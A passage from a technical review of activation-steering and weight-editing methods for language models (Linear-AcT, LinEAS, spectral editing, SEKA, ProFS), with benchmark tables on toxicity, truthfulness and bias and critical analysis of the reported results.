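| AURA | 21.20 | 32.88 | 52.73 | 25.34 | 40.47 | 65.37 |
| ITI-C | 24.53 | 37.06 | 51.39 | 30.11 | 45.41 | 64.71 |
| Mean-AcT | 25.07 | 38.68 | 51.81 | 32.88 | 48.23 | 64.83 |
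| Linear-AcT | 26.00 | 40.17 | 51.47 | 33.22 | 48.69 | 64.78 |

The MC1 scores rose by 4.95 and 7.76 percentage points, or by factors of about 1.24 and 1.30. In a summary on Apple's website, Rodríguez and colleagues incorrectly describe these gains as increases of "4.9x and 7.5x". Both models still choose a false answer to about two thirds or more of the questions.

Mean-AcT achieved 81% of the MC1 gain on Gemma2-2B and 96% on Llama3-8B. The remaining 0.93 points on Gemma2-2B exceed the spread between runs, so scaling probably helped there, but the remaining 0.34 points on Llama3-8B are within that spread.

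The type of site mattered far more than the scaling. Both methods did best when they edited all the normalisation steps. Neither raised MC1 by even one point at Gemma2-2B's attention or MLP outputs, while ITI-C raised it by 3.5 points at the MLP outputs. Linear-AcT lowered MMLU accuracy to 61.0% on average at the MLP outputs of Llama3-8B, with large differences between runs, while Mean-AcT kept it at 65.0%. Rodríguez and colleagues claim that their method is robust to the choice of layer, but this holds better for toxicity on Gemma2-2B than here.

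### Why scaling adds so little

Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the standard deviations of toxic and non-toxic activations in Gemma2-2B and found that they differ. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the spreads are equal and the two maps are therefore nearly identical. They also plotted selected coordinates after the edit, and the Linear-AcT values overlapped the target distribution well. The scaling works as intended on the fitting data, but adding it does not make the generated text less toxic.

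Perhaps the behaviour depends mostly on where activations lie on average, and the layers above aren't sensitive to moderate changes in spread. Pooling is another plausible cause, since text averages understate the spread of the tokens that the edit acts on. Suppose the text averages have a variance of 1 in the source and 4 in the target, and tokens vary within each text with a variance of 8 in both sets. Fitting to the averages gives a slope of 2. The tokens have total variances of 9 and 12, so fitting to them gives a slope of only about 1.15, and a slope of 2 would inflate the source tokens' variance to 36. The mean shift has no fitted slope, so it avoids this problem.

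Nobody appears to have tested whether pooling is the cause by fitting Linear-AcT on individual tokens. If it is, the scaling term could be more useful than it appears from these results. In the published results, scaling gives a small gain on one truthfulness test and makes the text slightly more varied, but it makes Gemma2-2B's text somewhat less fluent.

### Learning the same map by gradient

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) also gives each coordinate a slope and an intercept, but fits them by gradient descent instead of in closed form. The method, called *LinEAS* in the final version of the paper, sorts the edited source values and the target values at every site, adds up the squared differences, and reduces the total over all sites. The fit therefore accounts for how an edit at an early layer affects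 later layers. The target texts run through the unedited model, so the procedure penalises overshooting of the kind in the two-site example.

Fitting took 564 seconds with 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, compared with 16 seconds for Linear-AcT. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier flagged, first on RealToxicityPrompts and then on TET (Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity), a harder set of 2,546 prompts. Each method uses its best type of site.

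| Model | Unedited | Linear-AcT, 32 sentences | LinEAS, 32 sentences | Linear-AcT, 1,024 sentences | LinEAS, 1,024 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 / 23.1 | 1.50 / 13.9 | 1.07 / 12.7 | 0.95 / 11.6 | 0.90 / 12.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00 / 13.4 | 1.60 / 7.8 | 0.73 / 4.0 | 1.07 / 6.1 | 0.95 / 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 / 18.6 | 2.23 / 11.1 | 2.30 / 12.1 | 1.42 / 9.4 | 1.70 / 9.5 |
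| Qwen-7B | 3.92 / 25.2 | 2.25 / 16.0 | 1.88 / 15.4 | 1.65 / 13.6 | 1.52 / 13.9 |

Training improved the results on three of the four models with 32 sentences per set, but with 1,024 it clearly helped only on Gemma2-2B's TET prompts. The first version of the paper describes LinEAS as winning by a large margin on TET with the larger sample, but its figures show Linear-AcT slightly ahead on the other three models. On Gemma2-2B, a tuned ITI-C beat both methods, at 0.30% and 2.7%.

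LinEAS was much less sensitive than Linear-AcT to the choice of site. With 32 sentences, Linear-AcT at certain normalisation steps raised toxicity on DeepSeek-7B from 4.30% to 5.62%, while LinEAS at the same steps lowered it to 2.30%. The study selected these steps by their name in the model code, but steps with that name normalise the output of attention or the MLP in Gemma2 and the input to the MLP in DeepSeek-7B. This may explain why a site that suits Linear-AcT in one model fails in another.

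In the same tests, contrastive activation addition at every layer of Gemma2-2B, applied to the running vector without refitting, cut MMLU accuracy from 53.0% to 26.9%, barely above guessing. Applied only at the middle layer, it left accuracy at 51.5%. Double counting should be worst when the running vector is shifted at every layer, because each layer's gap already includes the earlier ones. Last-token fitting on only 32 sentences may also have contributed, since accuracy was 46.4% with 1,024 sentences.

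Closed-form maps also combine badly. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues fitted one map for each of five concepts, such as "fishing" and "elephant", and applied two in sequence. A single Linear-AcT map made its concept appear in 82% of generated sentences, compared with 73% for LinEAS. With two maps, both concepts appeared in 1.3% of sentences for Linear-AcT and up to 19% for LinEAS. Asking the model to include both concepts produced them in 17% of sentences. Some of the Linear-AcT text was incoherent. The second map multiplies the first map's shift by its own slopes and receives activations unlike those it was fitted on.

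*LinEAS* can also include a penalty that sets most slopes to 1 and most intercepts to 0, which leaves most coordinates unchanged. On Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of the coordinates reduced toxicity about as much as editing all of them, with slightly better perplexity and MMLU accuracy. Linear-AcT has no comparable way to choose coordinates jointly across layers.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also trains the strength, using a small logistic regression to set it for each activation. When the loss covered only source texts, the learned strengths were close to 1 everywhere. Training the regression to lower the strength required a second loss, which penalises changes to the activations of target texts.

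### Other tests of Linear-AcT

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) repeated the toxicity test on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B and reported lower toxicity with its own method than with Linear-AcT or Mean-AcT. That method computes each layer's shift differently and has no scaling term. As in the original tests, all the AcT-style edits lowered MMLU accuracy slightly more than other methods did.

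Abdullaev and colleagues used a map that treats each cluster of activations differently, and they report up to 43% less toxicity than with Linear-AcT. However, Makarov found that map statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT on two other models.

The interaction between layers can also be handled without gradient training. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, approximate each layer by a matrix, computed from the layer's derivatives at the average preferred activation. A standard formula from control theory then gives the corrections for all layers together, balancing the remaining error against the size of the edits. At each layer the edit is

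$$h \mapsto h + (c - v\cdot h)\,Kv ,$$

where $v$ is the unit vector along the difference of means, $c$ is the desired component along it, and $K$ is the matrix from the control formula. This is an affine map with $W = I - Kvv^\top$. Unlike a mean shift, it makes a smaller correction to an activation that is already close to the desired value. Skifstad and colleagues report better results than earlier steering methods on toxicity and truthfulness, but the user has to tune the desired component and the weights that balance error against edit size.

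## Keeping directions that vary with preferred answers: spectral editing

Qiu and colleagues' spectral editing of activations (SEA) splits each activation into directions. It then keeps, strengthens or drops each direction depending on how the model's ordinary activations vary together with those for preferred and for dispreferred answers. SEA has no target set, unlike mean shift, covariance matching and Linear-AcT, which all move source activations towards one.

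### Two matrices from three activations

SEA starts from the three last-token activations per prompt described earlier: $h$ for the prompt alone (the neutral activation), $h^+$ with the preferred answer and $h^-$ with the dispreferred one. Qiu and colleagues record them at the output of each MLP. With $n$ prompts, the two matrices are

$$\Omega^+ = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\,(h_i^+)^\top, \qquad \Omega^- = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\,(h_i^-)^\top .$$

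These matrices are cross-covariances only if the activations have mean zero, which the derivation assumes. If the means are not subtracted, each matrix gains an extra term, the product of two means, and its largest direction may reflect little more than the average activation.

The next step is an SVD of each matrix, $\Omega^+ = U^+S^+V^{+\top}$ and $\Omega^- = U^-S^-V^{-\top}$. The first columns of $U^+$ and $V^+$ are the unit vectors $u$ and $v$ for which $u\cdot h$ and $v\cdot h^+$ have the largest covariance, and the first singular value is that covariance. Each later pair maximizes the covariance among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The edit uses only the columns of $U^+$ and $U^-$, because these are the directions that apply to the neutral activation $h$.

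The number of directions that count as strong is the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ squared singular values make up at least a share $K$ of the sum of all the squares. For example, if the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.5, their squares are 100, 1 and 0.25. The first direction accounts for 98.8% of the sum and the first two account for 99.8%, so with a threshold of $K$ = 99%, $k$ is 2.

From $\Omega^+$, the method keeps the strongest directions, numbers 1 to $k^+$. From $\Omega^-$, it keeps the weakest, numbers $k^-$ to $d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. This gives two orthogonal projections:

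$$P^+ = \sum_{j\le k^+} u^+_j u_j^{+\top}, \qquad P^- = \sum_{j\ge k^-} u^-_j u_j^{-\top}.$$

When the model runs, the edit applies both projections to every token's activation $z$ and adds the results, $s = P^+z + P^-z$.

### What the sum keeps

The sum is easiest to understand when the two matrices share the same singular directions. Each direction then falls into one of four cases:

| Covariance with the neutral activation | Weak for dispreferred answers | Strong for dispreferred answers |
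|---|---|---|
| Strong for preferred answers | Doubled | Kept |
| Weak for preferred answers | Kept | Removed |

If the two matrices are identical, the sum changes only the $k$th direction, which both projections include. The edit therefore depends on how the two matrices differ.

SEA can therefore miss the difference that a mean shift corrects. Suppose each preferred activation equals its dispreferred counterpart plus the same fixed vector. Subtracting the means makes the two cross-covariances identical, so the edit does almost nothing, although a mean shift would map the dispreferred activations exactly onto the preferred ones.

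The sum also explains why SEA can work with few examples. A Llama-2-7B activation has 4,096 coordinates, and with 25 prompts neither matrix has more than 25 non-zero singular values. Any direction orthogonal to all 25 neutral activations has a singular value of zero in both matrices, so $P^+$ drops it and $P^-$ keeps it. At least 4,071 dimensions therefore pass through the sum unchanged.

### Rescaling each coordinate

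Doubling and removing directions changes the size of the coordinates, so SEA rescales them. Let $z_{t,i}$ be coordinate $i$ of token $t$ before the edit and $s_{t,i}$ the same coordinate of the sum. The final value is

$$z'_{t,i} = s_{t,i}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau} z_{\tau,i}^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau} s_{\tau,i}^2}},$$

where both sums run over all tokens of the text. Each coordinate thus keeps its overall size across the text.

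Take a text of two tokens with activations (1,2) and (2,−1), and let one projection be onto (1,0) and the other onto (0.6,0.8).

1. The first projection gives (1,0) and (2,0).
2. The second gives (1.32,1.76) and (0.24,0.32).
3. The sums are (2.32,1.76) and (2.24,0.32).
4. Across the two tokens, each original coordinate has size $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. The summed coordinates have sizes 3.22 and 1.79, so the factors are 0.69 and 1.25.
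5. The edited activations are (1.61,2.20) and (1.55,0.40).

The factors depend on the other tokens. If the second token were (2,1) instead of (2,−1), the first token would move to (1.31,1.65). Although the sum $P^++P^-$ is a fixed linear map, the whole edit is not, so an engineer can't merge it into the model's weights.

With a single token, the edit multiplies each summed coordinate $s_i$ by $|z_i|/|s_i|$, so the result is $|z_i|$ with the sign of $s_i$. If no $s_i$ is zero, the edit can only keep or flip the sign of each $z_i$. For example, when each vector is edited alone, (1,2) is unchanged and (2,−1) becomes (2,1).

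This case could arise whenever the model generates text. Huang (2026) explains in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a model normally stores its computations for earlier tokens and processes only the newest one at each step. If the rescaling covers only the tokens in the current step, the prompt receives the full edit and every generated token after the first step receives only sign flips. In the README published with their code, Qiu and colleagues call the rescaling option "l2_norm" but don't specify which tokens it covers. Their example uses the standard generation function, which stores earlier computations by default, so sign flips are a real possibility.

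In multiple-choice scoring, the model usually processes the question and a candidate answer together, so later words of the answer can affect the edit to earlier ones. The score is then no longer strictly a left-to-right probability. The distortion is probably small, because most of the tokens come from a long prompt that all the candidates share.

### Truthfulness

Qiu and colleagues computed the projections from HaluEval and tested them on TruthfulQA, which is harder than fitting on one half of TruthfulQA and testing on the other. But they chose $K$ and the number of edited layers by cross-validation on TruthfulQA. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two trained judges scored free-form answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the "Both" column combines the two. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. DoLa compares the predictions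 of different layers, and ICD compares the model with a version of itself prompted to hallucinate.

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful | Informative | Both | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.96 | 54.68 | 47.4 | 69.4 | 33.3 | 4.90 |
| LoRA, 1,000 examples | 35.74 | 54.61 | 48.6 | 91.1 | 42.6 | 5.16 |
| Inference-time intervention | 37.01 | 54.66 | – | – | – | 5.82 |
| DoLa | 32.97 | 60.84 | – | – | – | 5.60 |
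| ICD, prompt version | 37.87 | 57.77 | – | – | – | 9.67 |
| SEA, last 4 layers | 38.31 | 55.27 | 49.0 | 70.4 | 35.3 | 5.08 |
| SEA, last 21 layers | 39.41 | 57.15 | 50.7 | 68.1 | 33.7 | 5.93 |

SEA had the highest MC1 score, beating the unedited model by 2.45 points, or 20 of the 817 questions. But the 21-layer edit hardly changed the combined score for free-form answers, because it made them more truthful but less informative. LoRA had a far higher combined score, mainly because its answers were more informative. When the judges picked the best of three sampled answers, the edit raised the combined score from 50.3 to 51.3.

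According to the paper's introduction, SEA raises MC1 to 39.41 and takes 3.67% more time, but the time figure is for the four-layer version. The 21-layer version took 21% longer than the unedited model and slightly longer than inference-time intervention. It also applies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices per layer, a total of 705 million numbers, or about a tenth of the model's weight count. Computing the projections from 2,000 pairs took 152 seconds, compared with 1,190 seconds for LoRA training.

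On the other five models, SEA improved MC1 only slightly:

| Model | Unedited MC1 | With linear SEA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 37.7 | 37.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 30.4 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 34.3 | 35.1 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8 | 56.4 | 0.6 |

One question counts for 0.12 points, so the gain on the 70B model equals a single question, and the largest gain equals six or seven. MC2 fell by 0.1 on the two larger Llama models and didn't change on Gemma-2B. Qiu and colleagues call the improvements consistent. The MC1 changes are consistent in sign, but the result on Llama-2-7B is clearly an outlier.

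### What the ablations show

The ablations use the 21-layer edit of Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the unedited MC1 score is 36.96:

| Version | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SEA | 39.41 | 57.15 |
| $P^+$ only | 26.56 | 53.32 |
| $P^-$ only | 34.88 | 52.61 |
| Average of the two, no rescaling | 35.86 | 54.01 |
| Preferred and dispreferred exchanged | 35.13 | 53.38 |
| Top 3 layers only | 38.43 | 55.77 |
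| Bottom 3 layers only | 36.23 | 54.56 |

Using either projection alone makes the model worse than leaving it unedited, as the algebra suggests. $P^+$ discards everything outside a limited set of strong directions, including all the directions that never appeared in the examples. $P^-$ discards the strongest directions, which probably carry much of what the model needs to answer any question.

Swapping the two sets of answers is the most useful control. It produces the same kind of edit with the opposite goal, and that edit scored 4.3 points lower than the intended one. The projections therefore contain information about which answers are preferred.

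Averaging the two projections without rescaling gives a fixed linear map, and it scored below the unedited model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging disrupts the correlations between activations. A simpler explanation is that the average halves activations along every direction that the sum would leave unchanged. The ablation doesn't include the plain sum $P^++P^-$, which would be a better test of whether SEA needs rescaling that depends on the text.

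The pooling rule mattered a great deal. Using the average activation over all tokens, or the activation of a randomly chosen token, instead of the last token's gave an MC1 score of 36.96, the same as the unedited model's. Most tokens in these examples belong to a long prompt of instructions and several solved questions. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt's activations are the same whichever answer follows. Averaging over them makes $\Omega^+$ and $\Omega^-$ nearly identical, so the edit has almost no effect. Average pooling worked best for Linear-AcT on MMLU, so the right pooling rule depends on the method and on how much text the two sets share.

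Qiu and colleagues also tried values of $K$ from 95% to 99.99% while editing one to five layers. Scores peaked at about 99.5% and then declined. A higher threshold adds weak and noisy directions to $P^+$ and removes more directions from $P^-$.

To find which layers carry information about truthfulness, they computed the cross-covariance between each layer's activations and the label, and added up its singular values. This sum was largest in the upper layers of most models, which is consistent with the better result from editing the top three layers, though in the Gemma models it was also high in the bottom layers. When the activations are centred and the two classes have equally many examples, the sum is proportional to the distance between the class means. It therefore measures the gap that a mean shift would close, not the covariance structure that SEA edits, so the layers where it is largest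 needn't be the best ones for SEA.

MC1 generally rose further as the number of demonstrations grew from 25 to 2,000.

### Editing through a nonlinear function

On BBQ, the linear edit raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat only from 43.0% to 43.8%. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the data: in two-dimensional plots of the activations, preferred and dispreferred answers separated fairly well for HaluEval but not for BBQ. Their nonlinear version passes every coordinate through a function $\phi$, computes and applies the projections to the transformed values, and then converts the result back. They tried three functions: the hyperbolic tangent, the exponential linear unit (ELU, which leaves positive values alone and compresses negative ones), and the squared exponential

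$$\phi(z) = \exp\!\big(-z^2/2\alpha^2\big).$$

The squared exponential worked best, but it has no true inverse, because $z$ and $-z$ give the same result. The paper's formula for converting back, $-2\alpha^2\log y$, also lacks a square root. With $\alpha = 1$, the value −0.5 becomes 0.88, which the printed formula converts back to 0.25. So converting an activation and then converting it back changes it considerably, even without any projection. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion is lossy.

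The test used 5,246 BBQ questions in the disambiguated form, where "unknown" is always wrong. The prompt already contained four solved examples and an instruction to treat groups equally. In the table, "wrong person" is the share of answers that were neither correct nor "unknown". The last column is the share of stereotypical answers on questions whose correct answer goes against the stereotype.

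| Method | Correct (%) | "Unknown" (%) | Wrong person (%) | Bias score | Stereotypical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.0 | 19.6 | 37.4 | 5.8 | 52.0 |
| LoRA | 44.7 | 27.0 | 28.3 | 4.3 | 40.4 |
| SEA, linear | 43.8 | 18.5 | 37.7 | 6.1 | 51.9 |
| SEA, ELU | 46.6 | 14.3 | 39.1 | 8.1 | 52.6 |
| SEA, tanh | 48.1 | 11.3 | 40.6 | 7.3 | 51.8 |
| SEA, squared exponential | 56.2 | 8.1 | 35.7 | 2.0 | 42.6 |

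The squared exponential raised accuracy by 13.2 points, but "unknown" answers fell by 11.5 points, and the model named the wrong person almost as often as before. The other two functions also raised accuracy, but with them the model named the wrong person more often and had a higher bias score. LoRA raised accuracy only a little but reduced wrong-person answers the most. Much of SEA's apparent gain in fairness therefore comes from the model answering "unknown" less often, although the squared exponential did more than that, since it also lowered the bias score and stereotype rate.

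The gain varied widely between models. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points on Llama-2-13B and by 12.2 on Llama-2-70B, where wrong-person answers fell from 36.7% to 28.6%. It rose by 2.7 points on Gemma-2B, 3.7 on Gemma-7B and 1.1 on Mistral-7B, which already answered 94.6% of the questions correctly. Qiu and colleagues used different functions for different models and edited only the top one to three layers. Linear SEA changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on these five models, and lowered it on Gemma-7B.

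The nonlinear results are hard to interpret because the ablations cover only the linear edit on TruthfulQA. They don't test the nonlinear transformation and its approximate inverse without any projection, or with the preferred and dispreferred sets swapped. Some of the gain on BBQ may come from distorting the activations in the top layers, regardless of which directions the projections select.

The nonlinear edit did transfer to CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence or to a less stereotypical counterpart. The model assigned a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence in 64.2% of pairs before the edit, 64.1% after the linear edit and 58.0% after the nonlinear one, where 50% means no overall preference. On pairs about race, the rate fell from 53.2% to 45.5%, crossing 50% and ending slightly further from it than before.

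Combining truthfulness and bias examples in one edit worked poorly for the linear version. Its MC1 score was 36.84, just below the unedited score, and its BBQ accuracy was 43.2%. The nonlinear version kept most of its gain on BBQ, at 54.4%, but its MC1 score was only 37.09. Perhaps the two goals involve different directions, and pooling the examples makes both less distinct.

### Losses on other tasks

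Qiu and colleagues ran the edited versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on six other benchmarks, including HellaSwag for common sense, Natural Questions for factual question answering, and GSM8K and MathQA for mathematics.

| Benchmark | Unedited | Truthfulness edit, linear | Bias edit, linear | Bias edit, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Natural Questions | 22.8 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
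| GSM8K | 22.4 | 22.7 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| MathQA | 31.7 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| ToxiGen | 51.2 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 |

The linear edits did little harm, but the bias edit also achieved little. The nonlinear edit lost 7.9 points on Natural Questions, about a third of the model's correct answers, and 5.9 points on HellaSwag. MMLU fell by only 1.2 points, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

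Qiu and colleagues scored ToxiGen as a multiple-choice task, by which answer the model gives the highest probability, so the score doesn't measure the toxicity of text the model generates. They still read the higher score as a sign that the bias edit also reduces toxicity. They didn't report perplexity, and their evidence for fluency is a pair of sample answers. In one, the unedited model generated the claim that bumblebee flight is impossible "according to the laws of aerodynamics", and the edited model generated an explanation of how the wings produce lift.

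In a review, Huang identifies SEA's main limitation as its dependence on calibration data and edit locations. The settings that Qiu and colleagues chose support this. In the same model, the best truthfulness edit covers 21 layers and the best bias edits cover two or three, with different values of $K$.

### A later test on conflicting knowledge

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) ran SEA as a baseline on a different problem, in which a model answers a question about a fact it has memorised after reading a passage that contradicts that fact. An edit can aim for either the memorised answer or the passage's answer. Their own method, SpARE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents an activation as a small number of active features. They tuned the settings of all the methods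 on a development set.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the intended one, first on the NQSwap dataset and then on Macnoise.

| Edit | Aim: memory, Llama3-8B | Aim: memory, Llama2-7B | Aim: memory, Gemma2-9B | Aim: passage, Llama3-8B | Aim: passage, Llama2-7B | Aim: passage, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 / 19.0 | 22.2 / 22.4 | 26.3 / 17.1 | 42.7 / 69.4 | 41.7 / 62.4 | 46.0 / 59.3 |
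| Activation addition | 37.9 / 26.2 | 31.4 / 27.5 | 27.7 / 29.8 | 51.9 / 73.0 | 47.5 / 69.6 | 46.9 / 59.7 |
| SEA, linear | 21.0 / 12.8 | 23.7 / 15.6 | 24.4 / 28.1 | 43.6 / 69.8 | 47.7 / 67.3 | 53.0 / 60.3 |
| SEA, squared exponential | 13.6 / 14.2 | 16.7 / 16.2 | 23.8 / 28.1 | 57.1 / 72.0 | 48.0 / 68.2 | 61.5 / 61.5 |
| SpARE | 47.5 / 30.7 | 43.8 / 35.4 | 44.1 / 35.5 | 77.7 / 92.2 | 69.3 / 87.3 | 73.8 / 88.0 |

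When the aim was to have the model give the passage's answer, both versions of SEA beat the unedited model in all six settings, though sometimes by less than the spread between runs. When the aim was the memorised answer, linear SEA did worse than the unedited model in four settings, and squared-exponential SEA did worse in five. Activation addition beat the unedited model in every setting for both aims.

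Zhao and colleagues suggest that editing dense activations fails because many features overlap in the same coordinates, so a small change affects several at once. They also note that every method had more trouble steering towards memory. Neither point fully explains why SEA so often moved the model away from memory when the aim was to make the model use it.

Alternatively, SEA may make these models rely less on memory whichever way a researcher fits it, particularly with the squared exponential. This would also be consistent with the earlier results, where the nonlinear edit helped on the disambiguated BBQ questions, which contain their answers in the text, and did the most damage on Natural Questions, which relies on facts the model has memorised. But on Macnoise, both versions of SEA raised Gemma2-9B's rate of memorised answers by 11 points, which contradicts this explanation. The missing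 controls on BBQ would help show whether it is right.

### Adding the projections instead

A successor method, SEKA, keeps the SVD step but drops the rescaling. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, use it to make a model attend more to words that the user has marked in a prompt. They edit attention keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives. To fit the projections, they compare the keys of the same words in a passage alone, with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. The edit of a key $k$ is

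$$k' = k + \tfrac12\big(g^+P^+k + g^-P^-k\big),$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are adjustable strengths.

With fixed strengths, this edit applies a single linear map for each attention head, $W = I + \tfrac12(g^+P^+ + g^-P^-)$, regardless of the other tokens. With both strengths at 1 and the projections from the earlier example, (1,2) always moves to (2.16,2.88). Because the edit adds to the original vector, a direction that both projections map to zero is unchanged, whereas SEA would remove it.

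SEKA is also more selective, editing only the marked tokens, and only in heads where the keys differ enough between relevant and irrelevant questions. Li and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier highlighting methods at handling conflicting knowledge, extracting occupations from biographies, and following instructions, and that it adds about 0.03 seconds per sample. SEKA still needs tuning for each task and model, so they developed a variant that combines several sets of projections according to the prompt.

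## Removing a toxic subspace from the weights

Spectral editing rescales each coordinate according to the rest of the text, so it has to run alongside the model. A plain projection uses the same matrix for every token, so an engineer can multiply it into the model's weights once. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) do this in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* with a method called ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which computes a few "toxic" directions from pairs of sentences and removes them from the output of the model's MLPs. They argue that the edit resembles one step of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train models on preferences.

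### The procedure

ProFS needs $N$ matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. Each sentence gives one vector per layer, $s_i$ for the toxic sentence of pair $i$ and $t_i$ for the non-toxic one. The method then takes four steps for each layer it edits.

1. Stack the differences $s_i - t_i$ as the rows of a matrix $T_0$.
2. Compute the average non-toxic vector $\mu_t$ and remove each row's component along it: $T = T_0\,(I - \mu_t\mu_t^\top/\lVert\mu_t\rVert^2)$.
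3. Take the SVD of $T$ and keep the $k$ right singular vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ with the largest weights.
4. Form the projection $P = \sum_j v_jv_j^\top$ and replace the MLP's output matrix $W$ with $(I-P)W$.

Uppaal and colleagues call step 2 centring, but it doesn't subtract the average difference. That matters, because a toxic component that is the same in every pair would otherwise disappear before the SVD. If $r_i$ are the rows of $T$, with mean $\bar r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, then

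$$\tfrac1N T^\top T = \bar r\,\bar r^\top + \Sigma_r .$$

The first singular direction is therefore a compromise between the mean-shift direction (with its component along $\mu_t$ removed) and the direction in which the pairs vary most.

Suppose $\mu_t = (0,0,10)$ and three pairs have the differences (2,0,1), (2,1,−1) and (2,−1,0). Step 2 sets the third coordinate of each difference to zero. The SVD then gives the directions (1,0,0), with singular value 3.46, and (0,1,0), with singular value 1.41. With $k=1$, the edit deletes the first coordinate of the MLP's output, so (3,1,5) becomes (0,1,5).

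### Folding an edit into a linear layer

The last operation of an MLP multiplies a vector $x$ of neuron activations by $W$. Matrix multiplication is associative, so

$$(I-P)(Wx) = \big((I-P)W\big)x .$$

Editing an activation while the model runs (left side) gives the same result as using an ordinary MLP with different weights (right side).

Any affine edit $f(h) = Ah + b$ can likewise be merged into an adjacent linear layer. If the layer before the edit computes $h = Wx + c$, the merged layer has weights $AW$ and bias $Ac + b$. If the layer after it computes $W'h + c'$, the merged layer has weights $W'A$ and bias $W'b + c'$. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) merges a subspace edit into the weights of the following layer. A mean shift changes only a bias, a coordinate-wise map also rescales the rows of $W$, and covariance matching changes the whole matrix. ProFS as written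 projects $W$ but not the bias $c$, so in a model with MLP biases, such as GPT-2, any toxic component of the bias stays.

An edit can be folded into the weights only if it is the same for every activation. This rules out the distance gate of Singh and colleagues, the range rule in Linear-AcT's toxicity tests, strengths computed separately for each activation, and edits applied only after the prompt.

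The edit's position also matters. As *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which projects weights to remove backdoors, writes it, each layer adds two terms to the running vector:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_\ell z^{\text{attn}}_\ell + W^{\text{mlp}}_\ell z^{\text{mlp}}_\ell .$$

Editing the running vector multiplies all three terms by $A$, while changing the MLP matrix affects only the last. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing these weights leaves the skipped term $h_{\ell-1}$ fixed. ProFS is therefore equivalent to editing only the MLP's output, and it does not remove toxic components from attention or earlier layers. In a small Llama model, the paper reports that the MLP's output was 40 to 70% of the size of the whole layer's output.

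Clearing a direction from the running vector completely requires projecting every matrix that writes to it, including the token embeddings, and using the same directions everywhere. But ProFS computes separate directions for each layer. Folding the projection into the next layer's weights doesn't help either, because a nonlinear normalisation step usually comes first. A mean shift avoids these problems because adding $b$ to the MLP's bias adds exactly $b$ to the running vector.

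Si, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 methods in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, and ProFS was the only one that edits parameters. They did not test it because it mainly targets toxic content. A weight edit adds no computation when the model runs, but a developer can't weaken it for a single request without keeping a second set of weights.

### The model behind the method

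Uppaal and colleagues justify the steps with a factor model, which treats each vector as a sum of a few hidden parts:

$$s_i = a_i\mu + Bf_i + Cc_i + u_i, \qquad t_i = a_i'\mu + Cc_i + u_i' .$$

Here $\mu$ is a direction shared by all text, which they associate with frequent words. The columns of $B$ are $k$ toxic directions and those of $C$ are context directions, with $f_i$ and $c_i$ saying how much of each the pair contains. The remaining terms are noise. Subtracting $t_i$ from $s_i$ cancels the context, and step 2 removes the part along $\mu$. What remains is

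$$T = F B_*^\top + G ,$$

where $B_*$ is $B$ without its component along $\mu$, the rows of $F$ are the $f_i$, and $G$ is the leftover noise. Without noise, the top $k$ singular directions would span the columns of $B_*$ exactly. With noise, the error satisfies

$$\lVert P - P_{B_*}\rVert \le \frac{C_k\,\lVert G\rVert}{\sigma_k(FB_*^\top)} ,$$

where $P_{B_*}$ is the projection onto the true toxic subspace, $C_k$ is a constant and $\sigma_k$ is the $k$th singular value. The norm of a matrix here is the most it can stretch a unit vector. In words, the error is at most proportional to the strength of the noise divided by the strength of the weakest toxic direction. Two projections of equal rank never differ by more than 1 in this norm, so the bound is informative only when the right side is below 1.

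For a single toxic direction and independent noise in every entry, the bound shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N + 1/\sqrt D$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ is the number of coordinates. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 coordinates, so up to an unknown constant factor, the bound is 0.17 for 50 pairs, 0.076 for 500 and 0.063 for 1,000. Most of the reduction should therefore come from the first few hundred pairs.

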